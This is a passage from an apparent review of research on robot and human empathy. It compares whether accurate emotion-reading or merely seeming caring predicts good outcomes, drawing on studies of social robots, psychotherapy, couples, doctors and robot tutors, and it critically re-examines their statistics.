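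The researchers assumed that the software could read emotions well enough from words alone. They checked this afterwards by having three annotators label the students' answers, but they did not ask the students what they had felt. They dropped three sessions in which the software's agreement with the annotators fell below 75%, counting near misses as half a match. Technical faults ruled out another five sessions, which left 19 students to compare with the 15.

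Students rated the adaptive Nao higher than the neutral Nao on both parts of PETS. It averaged 29.1 against 22.3 for emotional responsiveness (*d* of about 1.2), and 19.4 against 15.5 for understanding and trust (*d* of about 0.8). However, the adaptive Nao didn't persuade students to agree more with its advice, and they didn't disclose significantly more about themselves overall. The annotators rated students' answers to it as more personal at two of the 12 turns, but with that many turns, two differences could easily arise by chance.

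Some of the published *p*-values need correcting. A *p*-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. For understanding and trust, the paper gives *p* = 0.0003, but its test statistic (*t* = 2.46) implies about 0.02, so the rise in perceived empathy is still significant. The paper also reports that students credited the adaptive Nao with more desires and intentions (*p* = 0.048), but the test statistic for that difference (*t* = 1.16) implies about 0.25, which is not significant.

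It is much less clear that Nao's reading of the students caused the rise. The adaptive Nao also had colourful eyes and talked about its own feelings, for instance telling students that it had felt frustrated or found the idea of caffeine disgusting. A Nao that used the same lines and colours, but in response to another student's emotions, might have scored just as well.

Dropping the badly matched sessions also removed some of the most useful evidence. For example, one student felt that Nao hadn't fully understood their answers, but the researchers excluded that conversation because its software score was 67%. Studying how people react to being misread would have meant keeping those sessions and checking whether ratings fell as the match got worse.

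### Kind words and repeated words

Gomez and colleagues avoided some of these problems by varying two kinds of responsiveness independently, although their counsellor had only a virtual body. Each of the 20 participants had four short conversations with it, answering moderately personal questions. In two conversations, the language model had instructions to acknowledge feelings, offer light reassurance and refer back to details the person had mentioned. In the other two, it kept to professional, task-focused language. The counsellor mimicked the participant's facial expressions and posture in one conversation of each kind.

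Participants then rated the counsellor on 12 traits, including warm, caring and responsive. The average totals were:

| | Without mimicry | With mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral wording** | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| **Attuned wording** | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attuned wording raised the total by 6.9 points on average (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 12), and mimicry raised it by 2.8 points (about −2 to 8). Only the effect of wording was significant, but the intervals overlap too much for the study to establish that wording had the larger effect. Mimicry also depended on the participants, since the counsellor had nothing to copy when someone sat still with a neutral face.

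The attuned wording combined kindness with attention to detail, and the study can't separate their effects. Participants' comments suggest that the detail mattered. One wrote that the counsellor "used specific words I used", which made them feel seen. Another liked the way it rephrased their answer to lead into the next question. A language model can do both from an accurate transcript, without any estimate of what the person feels, so this is probably the easiest way for a robot to seem understanding.

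Even so, participants' ratings were moderate. On three questions about how attuned the counsellor was, the attuned versions averaged 12 on a scale from 3 to 21, the midpoint, and the neutral versions averaged about 10.

Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026), in *Closing the Affective Loop*, tested more directly whether emotion readings add anything to the words. Five people each talked for five minutes to two versions of Misty II, a small programmable robot. Both versions used the same language model to write short, supportive replies. In one version the model received only what the person had said, while in the other it also received estimates of the emotion in the person's words and face and of the emotion the robot was expressing.

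With the extra information, the average rating for praising the user rose from 4.4 to 5.4 out of 7, and the rating for encouragement rose from 5.4 to 6.2. The rating for "The robot understood my talk" fell from 5.4 to 5.2, and the rating for displaying empathy stayed at 5.6. In a group of five, one person changing their rating by one point shifts the average by 0.2, so the drop is meaningless by itself, and even the larger gains are only suggestive.

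Still, the pattern is worth testing in a bigger study, because we would expect it if emotion estimates made the robot more encouraging but not more perceptive. Pang and colleagues also found that the robot's emotional expression followed the user's more closely in the new version, but they calculated this from the system's own estimates of both, which may have been wrong.

### How much a warm manner does by itself

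The clearest evidence that a robot's manner affects people's impressions comes from an experiment by James and colleagues, described by Gena and colleagues, in which a healthcare robot spoke the same lines in either an empathic or a robotic voice. Ninety-five percent of participants preferred the empathic voice, although they noticed that the words hadn't changed. They heard kindness and concern in it and thought the robot was more engaged with the patient. These impressions couldn't have come from better inferences about the patient's feelings, because the robot said the same things in both voices.

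Changing a robot's wording is a less dependable way to make it seem warm. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), people talked to a robot or a chatbot that used either an empathetic or a non-empathetic tone. Perceived empathy averaged 25.3 for the empathetic robot and 25.7 for the non-empathetic one, compared with 24.1 and 24.8 for the corresponding chatbots. None of the differences was significant, and some participants' comments showed that they hadn't found the empathetic versions empathetic. A language model's ordinary replies may already sound so sympathetic that an instruction to be kinder adds little. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a "warm" prompt makes a robot seem warmer to users.

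People can also see an agent as empathetic when its task has little to do with feelings. *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023) involved about 200 people and an agent that succeeded or failed at recognising images. On a 12-item empathy questionnaire, the version with added empathy scored an average of 29.9, compared with 26.9 for the version without it, a modest effect (*d* of about 0.4). The questionnaire covered both caring and understanding, including whether the robot had imagined the user's point of view.

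The effect of an expressive manner may depend heavily on who is rating the robot. Lillo, Saracco and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between empathy and attribution of mental states to robots*, had 34 adults and 34 children and teenagers talk to a virtual Nao. Half of each group talked to an expressive version and half to an apathetic one. Adults rated the expressive version's capacity for emotion at 7.5 out of 10 and the apathetic version's at 1.9, while the younger group gave 7.7 and 7.5. The younger group was so enthusiastic about both versions that the expressive one had little room to score higher.

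The expressive Nao responded to the user's emotions, expressed its own, moved about and was more cheerful, so the large difference among adults can't be attributed to any one of these. Lillo and colleagues also recruited whoever was available, and most of the children came from one dance school. The study is still a useful warning to anyone testing a robot for children. High ratings from a seven-year-old may mean only that the child likes robots, and a scale on which the control robot already scores 7.5 out of 10 is a poor way to detect improvement.

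Accuracy might also make a robot less appealing. *Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023) found in two experiments, with 335 and 536 people, that people thought robots that could read thoughts were eerie, and robots that could read emotions were less eerie. This is mostly reassuring for social robots, but a robot that tells a woman she is ashamed *because her colleagues were watching* is partly reading her thoughts, and she could feel exposed as well as understood.

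### Apologies and repairs

A robot that has misread someone could notice and apologise, but researchers have mostly studied apologies for ordinary mistakes, such as stopping in the wrong place. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026), 40 people filled bags with sweets while Temi, a wheeled service robot, brought them the materials. By design, Temi stopped too far away for them to reach their items on two of its three rounds. It then came back and gave either a scripted apology or one that a language model had adapted to the person's apparent emotion.

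People heard both kinds of apology in counterbalanced order and preferred the adapted one. However, the adapted apology was newly written as well as matched to the person's emotion, so people may just have liked that it was less formulaic. Giving some of them an apology written for another person's reaction would have shown whether the match mattered.

Face-reading software can mistake concentration for anger, which could lead a robot to keep apologising to a contented worker. Hong and colleagues tested this on 36 videos of people working with a robot. They compared an older face classifier with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and used the word-counting program VADER to score how positive each system's description was. On a scale from −1 to 1, the classifier's output scored an average of 0.43 lower than onlookers' descriptions.

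Hong and colleagues take this as evidence for Gemini, whose descriptions were biased in the opposite direction. But the descriptions from the version they put in Temi were 0.58 more positive than the onlookers', so its directional bias was, if anything, larger. When the researchers made it choose a single emotion label, as the older classifier did, it did not match the onlookers significantly better than the classifier. A robot that overestimates how content people are will rarely insult someone who is concentrating, but it may fail to apologise to someone who is quietly fed up.

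In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot used facial expressions and sound to express regret after making errors in delivery and information-gathering tasks. People felt better about the interaction afterwards, but their belief in the robot's reliability only partly recovered. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing it correct the mistake, and people became less willing to give it tasks after as few as two errors. For the information task, the researchers recommend that the robot show its evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace, and let people verify its answer. A robot that misreads an emotion might similarly say what it thought the person felt and ask whether that was right.

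A smoother conversation can also increase trust without a matching improvement in task performance. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with a responsive robot rated their trust in it at 67 on average, compared with 39 for those with the control robot. Their average accuracy on the task was 66%, compared with 60% in the control group, but this difference was not significant. The groups had only 14 and 10 people, so the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. As in the Nao study, the results exclude sessions in which communication broke down badly (five of 29), so they describe how people feel about a responsive robot when it works.

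### Which misreadings people notice

People are very good at noticing a robot's ordinary errors. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) found that users reacted to almost 98% of the errors it examined outside the laboratory. For 58% of errors, the user volunteered information about what had gone wrong. When errors came one after another, people often turned negative, jeering at the robot or predicting its next mistake. The first reaction came 19 seconds after the error on average, so a system that listens for complaints only in the first second or two would miss many of them.

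A misread feeling is easier to overlook because users can notice it only if the robot says something they can check. Cramer's thesis includes examples of both vague and checkable remarks, from a later experiment in which a system sent messages to people searching a building for chemical containers. "This can be annoying" is true of almost any interruption, but someone who wasn't worried would know at once that "You appear worried about finishing" was wrong.

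Bad timing is hard to hide with either sort of remark. Several of the virtual counsellor's users complained that it cut them off or started talking while they paused to think, including in some attuned conversations. One doubted that it had registered their answers at all. People who are interrupted can conclude that a robot wasn't listening without knowing what it inferred, so misjudging a pause may reduce its perceived empathy more than guessing an emotion wrong.

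Users can also notice a misreading and forgive it. The woman in the kitchen knows she is ashamed, not exhausted, but she may take "you must be exhausted" as a clumsy attempt at kindness and rate the robot highly for caring. Something similar could explain the cheerful iCat's ratings, since viewers trusted it less, which suggests that they noticed the mismatch. An evaluator can distinguish errors that users forgive from errors they miss by asking both "Was the robot right about how you felt?" and "Did it seem to care?", then comparing the answers with the robot's log and the user's own report. A user who says the robot was wrong but still feels cared for has forgiven the error. If she says it was right when it was wrong, the warm wording has hidden the error from her, and neither her ratings nor her complaints will help a developer find it.

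## Which measure predicts good outcomes between people

Whether a hidden misreading does harm depends on whether people benefit from being read correctly or from feeling cared for. The longest record comes from psychotherapy, where researchers have compared both measures with clients' progress since the 1960s. Smaller bodies of research cover couples, and doctors and their patients.

### Empathy ratings and therapy outcomes

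In 2011, Elliott and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It included 224 correlations between therapists' empathy and outcomes, from 59 groups of clients totalling 3,599 people. The outcomes included depression scores, abstinence from drinking and clients' own judgements of how much they had changed. The overall correlation was 0.31, but it varied with how researchers had measured empathy.

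| Measure of empathy | Number of results | Correlation with outcome | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's rating of the therapist | 38 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Observer's rating of the therapist | 27 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Therapist's rating of themselves | 11 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Therapist's accuracy about the client | 5 | 0.08 | Under 1% |

The clients mostly rated their therapists with the *Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory*, a 1962 questionnaire that covers the therapist's empathy, genuineness and positive regard for the client, and how unconditional that regard is. The observers were mostly trained raters who listened to a few minutes of tape and judged whether the therapist's replies detracted from what the client had expressed, matched it or added to it. The accuracy studies mostly tested how well therapists could predict a client's answers to a personality or symptom questionnaire.

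The correlation for accuracy was the only one that did not differ significantly from zero, and it was significantly lower than the correlation for clients' ratings. In a longer version of the analysis, Elliott and colleagues report that the four correlations did not differ significantly overall, but this looks like a copying error. Their test statistic (2.39) is identical to the one they give for a comparison between schools of therapy, and their other figures imply a value of about 18.6, which would be significant. The test that gives 18.6 is less decisive than it sounds, because it ignores how much the results varied within each measure.

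The pattern held as more studies became available. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) analysed 82 groups with 6,138 clients and found an overall correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than empathic accuracy did. Clients' ratings again did best, according to a summary by Mad in America, a mental-health website.

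Five results provide no evidence that predicting clients' views of themselves is effective, but this is weak grounds for concluding that a therapist needn't be right about a client as long as the client feels understood. Elliott and colleagues (2011) come close to that conclusion when they cite the lack of evidence in advising therapists not to assume that they are mind readers.

### Why 0.08 says little about accuracy

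If the five accuracy studies were of average size for the meta-analysis, they had about 300 clients in total, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation would run from roughly −0.03 to 0.19. That range would exclude an association as strong as the one for clients' ratings but include a modest one. The estimate may also be slightly low, because Elliott and colleagues counted a result as zero when a study reported only that it was not significant.

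A more serious problem is what the studies measured. A therapist who predicts how a client will fill in a symptom checklist shows a general grasp of the client, which may have little to do with noticing that the client has just become ashamed. Much of this grasp could also be stereotype accuracy, since a therapist who knows that depressed people usually sleep badly can complete a good part of the checklist without listening to the client. As of 2011, Elliott and colleagues knew of no study comparing therapy outcomes with accuracy as measured by Ickes's video-cued recall. The figure of 0.08 therefore doesn't show whether it helps to follow someone's feelings during a conversation, which is what most designers want a social robot to do.

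Noise in the accuracy scores could hide a real association too. Classical test theory gives the size of this effect:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the accuracy score × reliability of the outcome score)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. Suppose the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.20 between accuracy and outcomes would then appear as about 0.11. But to shrink a true correlation of 0.32 to 0.08, the accuracy scores would need a reliability below 0.1, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

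The observers' ratings also provide some evidence for accuracy. A rater who decides that a reply "carries forward" the client's meaning is partly judging whether the therapist understood what the client said. The rater can't check the client's private feelings, but a therapist who kept missing the point would score badly. Elliott and colleagues take the correlation of 0.25 as a sign that accurate responses are useful.

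### Does feeling understood come first?

Clients' ratings, by contrast, may look more predictive than they are. In many studies the client rated both the therapist's empathy and the result of the therapy, which could produce a halo effect. On the Barrett-Lennard inventory, an early review of more than 20 studies found that empathy correlated at 0.62 with genuineness and at 0.53 with positive regard. In a later study, all three reflected a single overall impression, and the empathy scores correlated with it at 0.93. A client who ticks "understands me" may mostly be reporting that the therapist is good. Elliott and colleagues point out that satisfaction overlaps with feeling understood, although satisfaction ratings made up only 6% of their results.

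The direction of cause is also uncertain, because good outcomes may raise ratings of empathy. A client whose panic attacks have stopped has good reason to think that the therapist understood the problem. Observers' ratings, which aren't affected by the client's generosity, still predicted outcomes, but an observer who hears a client making progress may also be impressed by the therapist. In one study of a programme for problem drinkers, supervisors' ratings of the therapists' empathy correlated strongly with outcomes, at 0.82. The supervisors had not seen the outcome data, but they may have heard from the therapists how their clients were getting on.

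The best evidence against this explanation comes from work by the psychologist Timothy Anderson, which Elliott and colleagues describe. Before treatment began, therapists watched videos of difficult clients and responded to them. Raters scored the responses for interpersonal skills that included accurate empathy. Therapists with higher scores later had clients who did better, and Anderson's team found the same with a larger sample in 2009. Because the therapists gave their responses before treatment, their clients' improvement can't have raised the scores. However, the scores combined empathy with other skills, so any of the skills could have been responsible.

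An experiment would be more conclusive, but Elliott and colleagues consider it unethical to randomly assign clients to unempathic therapists. Nearly all the evidence from therapy is therefore correlational, for both felt empathy and empathic accuracy.

### Accuracy from session to session

Newer studies measure accuracy much closer to the way an evaluator would with a robot. After each session, the therapist estimates the client's state and the client reports it. Researchers then separate tracking accuracy from directional bias.

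The largest of these studies is *Therapist-Client Agreement in Assessments of Clients' Functioning* (2016), in which 77 therapists treated 384 clients. Therapists and clients both rated the client's functioning at every session, and the clients completed separate outcome measures before and after treatment. The therapists' ratings tended to rise and fall with the clients' own, and on average they were neither too high nor too low. Clients had better outcomes when their therapists' ratings followed their own more closely from session to session, but overestimating or underestimating clients' functioning made no significant difference.

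We would expect this result if accuracy helps, since a therapist has to notice a bad week to respond to it. But a client's improvement could also cause some of the apparent accuracy, because both sets of ratings climb when a client improves steadily. An analyst can check for this by removing each person's overall trend before measuring how well the two sets of ratings match. The same precaution makes sense in a long study with a robot.

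Two smaller studies looked at emotions. In *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019), 62 therapists estimated the positive and negative emotions of 93 clients after each session. Their estimates tracked both, more closely for negative emotions, but were too high for negative emotions and too low for positive ones, perhaps because people come to therapy to talk about what is wrong. The therapists' own moods partly accounted for their estimates, since they tended to assume that clients felt as they did.

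When therapists misjudged a client's *positive* emotions, the client reported more symptoms before the next session. Because the misjudgement came first, this is better evidence of an effect than two ratings from the same moment. But a client who is getting worse may also become harder to read.

By contrast, *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?* (2023), a study of 81 clients and 50 therapists, found that clients rated a session higher when the therapist had been accurate about their negative emotions. Accuracy about positive emotions made no significant difference. The association depended on how often the therapist used exploratory techniques, which help clients examine their feelings, but not on how often the therapist gave direction.

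The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns symptoms before the next session and the other concerns clients' opinions of the session they had just finished. People may like a therapist who sees that they are upset, and recover better with one who also sees when they are hopeful. But each study had fewer than 100 clients, so it is at least as likely that one of the patterns is due to chance. The dependence on technique is more useful to someone designing a robot. A correct inference helps a client only if the therapist responds to it suitably, and the same is probably true of a robot that detects shame but responds by suggesting a rest.

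### Empathic phrases

A therapist can easily *sound* empathic by restating what the client has just said or felt. This is called empathic reflection. If a client says he no longer knows what he wants, the therapist might reply, "So you feel lost." Language models also write such sentences easily. Gomez and colleagues tested a virtual counsellor and found that it got higher ratings when it used more attuned wording of this kind.

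As a predictor of benefit, the technique on its own does badly. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, pooled 43 groups with 2,710 clients and found that the largest of their overall estimates was a correlation of just 0.02. It made almost no difference when researchers measured the effect:

| When researchers measured the effect | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
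|---|---|---|
| During the session | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| After the session | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 |
| After therapy ended | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |

The result after a single session comes from only 72 clients, but the other two results are fairly precise. Reflections in which the therapist added a guess about what the client left unsaid did no better than simple ones. Elliott and colleagues suggest that guessing may give the therapist more chances to be wrong.

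This doesn't conflict with the correlation of 0.28 for empathy, because the studies counted reflections without judging their quality. In one transcript, a therapist went too far in explaining a client's feelings of failure. The client, Paula, fell silent, sighed deeply, paused for almost nine more seconds and said no. A count treats the therapist's explanation the same as a reflection that the client greets with "exactly!"

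Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research comparing skilful reflections with clumsy ones. Based on close study of transcripts, they recommend that therapists watch how the client responds to a reflection and correct it if it is wrong. A therapist who does this well doesn't have to guess right the first time. An evaluator could record how often a robot changes its inference after a user disagrees, and whether the new inference is closer to the user's own report.

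Sharing more of someone's feelings isn't always better either. In *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, Nook and Zaki (2026) split empathy into sharing someone's feelings, working out what they think and feel, and wanting them to be better off. They argue that sharing feelings can interfere with exposure therapy, in which clients deliberately face what they fear. A therapist who shares too much of a client's anxiety may offer constant reassurance, which feels kind but strengthens the client's belief that they couldn't have coped alone. Nook and Zaki cite studies in which therapists who described themselves as more empathic carried out exposure therapy less well. These studies are evidence about the therapists' technique rather than their clients' recovery, but they offer a plausible explanation of how a client could feel comforted without benefiting.

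### Couples

Research on couples has tested accuracy more thoroughly than research on therapy, often with Ickes's method. In *Empathic accuracy and relationship satisfaction*, Sened, Lavidor and colleagues pooled 21 studies with 2,739 participants, all of which measured how well people read someone they had just interacted with. The correlation between accuracy and satisfaction with the relationship was 0.13, small but statistically significant, and well within the likely range for the five therapy studies. The correlation was 0.17 for negative emotions and 0.07 for positive ones, and the latter was not significant. In *Seeing bad does good*, Rafaeli, Gadassi and colleagues found a similar difference in two daily-diary studies, where accuracy about a partner's bad moods mattered more to how people felt about the relationship.

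The answer also depends on how researchers define accuracy. An earlier meta-analysis by Fletcher and Kerr (2010), which covered various accuracy measures, found a correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and satisfaction.

In direct comparisons, felt understanding usually predicts good outcomes better than actual understanding does. Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being*, followed 199 newlywed couples and measured how well the partners felt they understood each other and how much they actually knew about each other. The two were unrelated. Feeling understood and feeling that one understood one's partner both predicted well-being in the relationship, but actual knowledge did not.

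Cohen, Schulz and colleagues (2012), in *Eye of the Beholder*, made a similar comparison using real conversations. Each of 156 couples discussed two recent incidents in which one partner had upset the other. Both partners then watched the video and continuously rated how they had felt. The researchers picked out six emotional 30-second clips, and for each one the partners reported their own feelings, what they thought the other had felt, and whether the other had been *trying* to understand. Ratings of the partner's effort to understand were more strongly linked to satisfaction than accuracy was, in both men and women.

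Women were also more satisfied when their partners read their negative emotions correctly, and both partners were more satisfied when women read men's negative emotions correctly. Cohen and colleagues had predicted the opposite because of research on *motivated inaccuracy*. Ickes and the psychologist Jeffry Simpson developed this idea, which is that people sometimes protect a relationship by failing to notice a threat to it. In a 1995 study of dating couples who felt insecure about their relationships, those who read each other less accurately were more likely to still be together several months later. In a 2003 study of married couples, people who accurately read a partner's relationship-threatening thoughts felt less close to them afterwards.

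Whether those results are bad depends on which outcome one cares about. A couple who stay together because neither has noticed how unhappy the other is may not be better off. Similarly, evaluators of home robots could be wrong to treat continued use as proof of benefit.

The halo effect can also distort satisfaction ratings, because the same person rates both their satisfaction and how well their partner understands them. This gives felt understanding an advantage as a predictor over accuracy, which partly depends on what the other partner reports. A few studies use outcomes that are less prone to this bias. *You just don't get it* linked feeling misunderstood to more stress, lower life satisfaction and a less healthy daily pattern of cortisol, a stress hormone. Feeling understood had less consistent benefits, predicting life satisfaction and motivation in only one of the paper's two studies.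 If the same is true of robots, avoiding misreadings that users notice may do more good than adding more signs of understanding.

### Doctors and their patients

In medicine, too, the recipient's impression predicts more than the helper's. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* compared how cancer patients and their doctors rated the doctor's empathy in the same consultation. The patients' ratings averaged 85 and the doctors' 62, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12. Patients who saw more empathy were more satisfied, had better emotional well-being, and had a larger drop in anxiety. The doctors' ratings were not significantly related to the patients' anxiety or satisfaction.

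The associations with anxiety were weak, with *p*-values of about 0.04. Since the researchers tested four outcomes, a couple of results like that could be due to chance. The links with satisfaction and well-being were much clearer, but they again come from patients who rated both the doctor and themselves. The study also doesn't test empathic accuracy, because the doctors rated their own empathy and didn't have to say what the patient felt.

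Helpers are poor judges of how they come across. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* reports an experiment in which people in the therapist's role rated their own empathy higher when they focused on the client's emotions than when they focused on solutions (58.4 against 56.3 on the Barrett-Lennard scale). Their clients gave almost the same rating either way (58.4 and 58.2). A robot's estimate of how well it is getting on with someone deserves at least as much suspicion, as the Nao's optimistic assessment of its own conversations suggests.

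### Comparing helpers instead of clients

Most of this research uses correlations across clients, which show whether people who feel understood do better. A company choosing between two robots needs to know whether the robot that makes people feel more understood on average will also get better results on average, which is a slightly different question.

A measure can predict which clients will recover without predicting which therapist will help more of them. Suppose two therapists each help half of their clients recover, and each therapist's recovered clients are mostly the ones who felt understood. Felt understanding will then predict recovery across clients. But if all clients rate one therapist as more understanding, perhaps because of a pleasant voice, choosing that therapist won't raise anyone's chances.

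*A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* examined the alliance, or working relationship, between therapists and young people in treatment for mental health problems or addiction. Alliance overlaps with empathy but isn't the same. Young people who reported a stronger alliance than their therapist's other clients did were more likely to have a good outcome, but therapists whose clients generally reported a strong alliance did not have significantly better outcomes than other therapists.

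One study of alliance can't establish that average ratings are useless for comparing helpers. The test on therapists' averages is weaker because there are always fewer therapists than clients. Each young person also rated only one therapist, so the part of the ratings that predicted outcomes includes some people's habit of rating anyone highly. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that the better-rated of two robots will help people more just because happy users tend to do well.

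An evaluator could also compare robots by adapting Anderson's videos. Each robot would reply to the same recordings of difficult users, and trained observers would rate the replies without knowing which robot produced them. The evaluator would then check whether the higher-scoring robot's users do better. Unlike the average client rating, scores of this kind have at least predicted which human therapists would get good results.

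## Which measure predicts good outcomes with robots

Teaching is the easiest place to test whether people benefit more from a robot that reads them correctly or from one that seems to care, because exams can measure learning without relying on opinions of the robot. de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, pooled 78 studies with 4,819 participants, comparing people who learnt with a robot and people who learnt without one. Learners with a robot did much better than people who had no lessons (*d* = 0.75) and slightly better than people who used a tablet or another screen (0.20). Compared with learners who had only a human teacher, those who had both a robot and a teacher did far better (0.88), while those who had a robot instead of a teacher did no better (−0.06).

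These averages show the benefit of having a robot at all, but not which kind of robot teaches best. Two of the studies that de Winter and colleagues describe suggest that learners' opinions are a poor guide to how much they learn. In a German study, learners called the robot an interesting and fun partner but learnt about as much as the control group (0.05). In a Dutch study, students learnt more with the robot (0.55) but gave it lower ratings for usefulness.

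### Do more sociable tutors teach better?

*The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) compared two versions of a Nao robot that taught 7- and 8-year-olds to recognise prime numbers. The social version copied a human tutor. It used the child's name, returned the child's gaze, waved when it said hello and gave extra practice on the divisions the child had got wrong. The asocial version taught the same lessons but looked away from the child and waved in the middle of sentences.

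The 12 children with the social robot improved from 5.8 to 7.2 out of 12 on average, and the 11 with the asocial robot improved from 6.3 to 8.5. Only the asocial group's gain was statistically significant, and Kennedy and colleagues wrote in their subtitle that a robot's social behaviour "can negatively affect" learning. However, they did not test the difference between the two gains, which was about 0.85 points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to 3.3, so the experiment can't establish that either robot taught better.

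The children saw the two robots differently. When asked what the robot was like, 64% of those with the asocial robot chose "teacher", compared with 17% of those with the social robot, most of whom called it a friend. Seeing the robot as a teacher was almost unrelated to how much a child improved (a correlation of −0.11). During the lesson on primes, children looked at the social robot for 27 seconds per minute and the asocial robot for 17, although the worked examples were on a screen. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the social robot's friendliness distracted the children, which is plausible but untested.

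Two years later, in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2017) compared these two robots with two others and a human tutor. Adults rated each tutor from a 42-second video, using a questionnaire about *nonverbal immediacy*, which is how far someone creates a sense of closeness through behaviour such as eye contact, gestures and leaning forward. Immediacy overlaps with warmth, but the questionnaire covers what the tutor did, not what it seemed to intend.

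| Tutor | Adults' rating of immediacy | Children's improvement (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot designed for low immediacy | 40.2 | 0.30 |
| Robot designed for high immediacy | 48.4 | 0.67 |
| Social robot | 49.0 | 0.51 |
| Asocial robot | 48.5 | 0.89 |
| Human | 47.7 | 0.89 |

Across the five tutors, immediacy correlated with learning at 0.70, which was not significant. The positive correlation depends entirely on the first robot, which had a dull voice, made no gestures and avoided looking at the child. Without that robot, the correlation is −0.77. Neither figure means much with so few tutors and only 11 or 12 children for each. Both are compatible with a threshold, where a very stiff robot teaches badly but friendliness beyond a certain point adds nothing.

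The questionnaire also did not distinguish the social robot from the asocial one, because it measures how much a tutor gestures, not whether the gestures come at the right time. Kennedy and colleagues point out that this matters less with human teachers, who usually time their gestures appropriately, such as waving when they say hello.

Other results are mixed. Kennedy and colleagues cite one experiment in which children learnt more of a new language from a supportive robot, and another in which children preferred a social robot but learnt no more from it. *Robot Tutoring Multiplications* (2020) tested several robot designs with primary school children in Hong Kong practising their times tables. Some children tended to bond with the robot, but this did not contribute significantly to their progress, perhaps because they spent so little time with it.

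Newer studies with language models have found a similar gap between liking a robot and benefiting from it. In *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025), 63 adults drew objects on a touch table while a robot tried to guess them. One version was friendly, while the other made snide remarks and put its hand to its face when it guessed wrong. People liked the friendly robot more but were not significantly more motivated. There was some evidence that they also scored more points with it. Both versions guessed with the same kind of image-recognition software, so a real difference in scores would probably mean that people drew more carefully for the friendly robot.

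*Teachy Mini* (2026) tested a robot tutor with university students. They rated one version significantly higher than the control version for behaving responsibly (5.5 against 4.5), but accepted both equally. Students with the higher-rated version gained 0.75 points on the test, while the control group gained none. This difference (*d* of about 0.5) was not significant, but the published statistics imply only about 12 students in each group, far too few to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the study doesn't show that the better impression failed to help learning.

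The effect of sociability may also depend on what the test measures. In *When Warmth Hurts Learning*, Wang and Deng (2026) independently varied how sociable an AI tutor was and how much agency it had. Sociability helped people remember the material, and agency helped them apply it to new problems, but tutors with both qualities made people worse at applying it. The tutors were not physical robots, but the result is a good reason to test both memory and understanding before deciding that a warm robot teaches well.

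### Tutors designed to be empathic

Few experiments have tested whether a robot's empathy improves learning rather than enjoyment. Alves-Oliveira, Sequeira and colleagues (2019), in *Empathic Robot for Group Learning*, ran two studies with a Nao robot in a school. In the first, 63 children with an average age of nearly 14 played a game about building a sustainable city. Some played in pairs with an empathic robot, others in pairs with a non-empathic one, and the rest in threes without a robot.

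The empathic robot estimated the group's mood and adapted its suggestions accordingly. It also matched its voice to the children's pitch and volume, and followed their positions more precisely with its gaze. The non-empathic robot did none of this, but it spoke and gestured about as often and taught the same material.

The researchers coded what the children said during the game. They counted a comment as part of a "meaningful conversation" if the child objected to something or took a position, such as "I disagree, without industry you cannot progress." Such comments made up 25% of the coded comments with the empathic robot, 12% with the non-empathic robot and 18% without a robot. The children with the empathic robot also spent less of their discussion on the score.

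This result is encouraging because the researchers observed the conversations instead of relying on the children's opinions of the robot, but it is less certain than it looks. The published percentages imply 39 meaningful comments out of 155 with the empathic robot, 14 out of 118 with the non-empathic robot and 22 out of 120 with no robot. That is about 3.5 meaningful comments per group with the empathic robot and 3.1 with no robot, although the groups without a robot had an extra child. The clearest contrast is therefore between the two robots, and the non-empathic one may have discouraged discussion.

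The statistical test treated all 393 comments as independent, but they came from only 28 groups, and one argumentative child can raise many objections. If comments from the same group correlated at just 0.1, the effective sample size would fall by more than half, and the overall result was already borderline significant.

Children showed no sign of learning more facts with the empathic robot. Scores on a 12-question test fell in all three conditions, from 9.3 to 7.9 with the empathic robot, 9.2 to 8.3 with the non-empathic one and 9.3 to 8.4 without a robot. The changes did not differ significantly between conditions. The children's written answers also did not improve more with the empathic robot.

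In the second study, 18 children had four sessions with the empathic robot over two months. Their average score on the factual test fell from 9.0 to 6.9 after the first session and was 7.3 at the end, still significantly below the starting score. Alves-Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the children had begun to question what they knew. A harder second test or boredom with repeated testing could also explain the drop, especially since scores fell without a robot in the first study. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the robot helped, harmed or made no difference.

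Although the children's test scores fell, most of them reported at the end that the robot had not been much help at first but had become more helpful over time. They were describing how well it helped them understand the game, and the game logs do show that they changed how they played. An evaluator who had only asked whether the robot was helpful would have missed the drop in scores.

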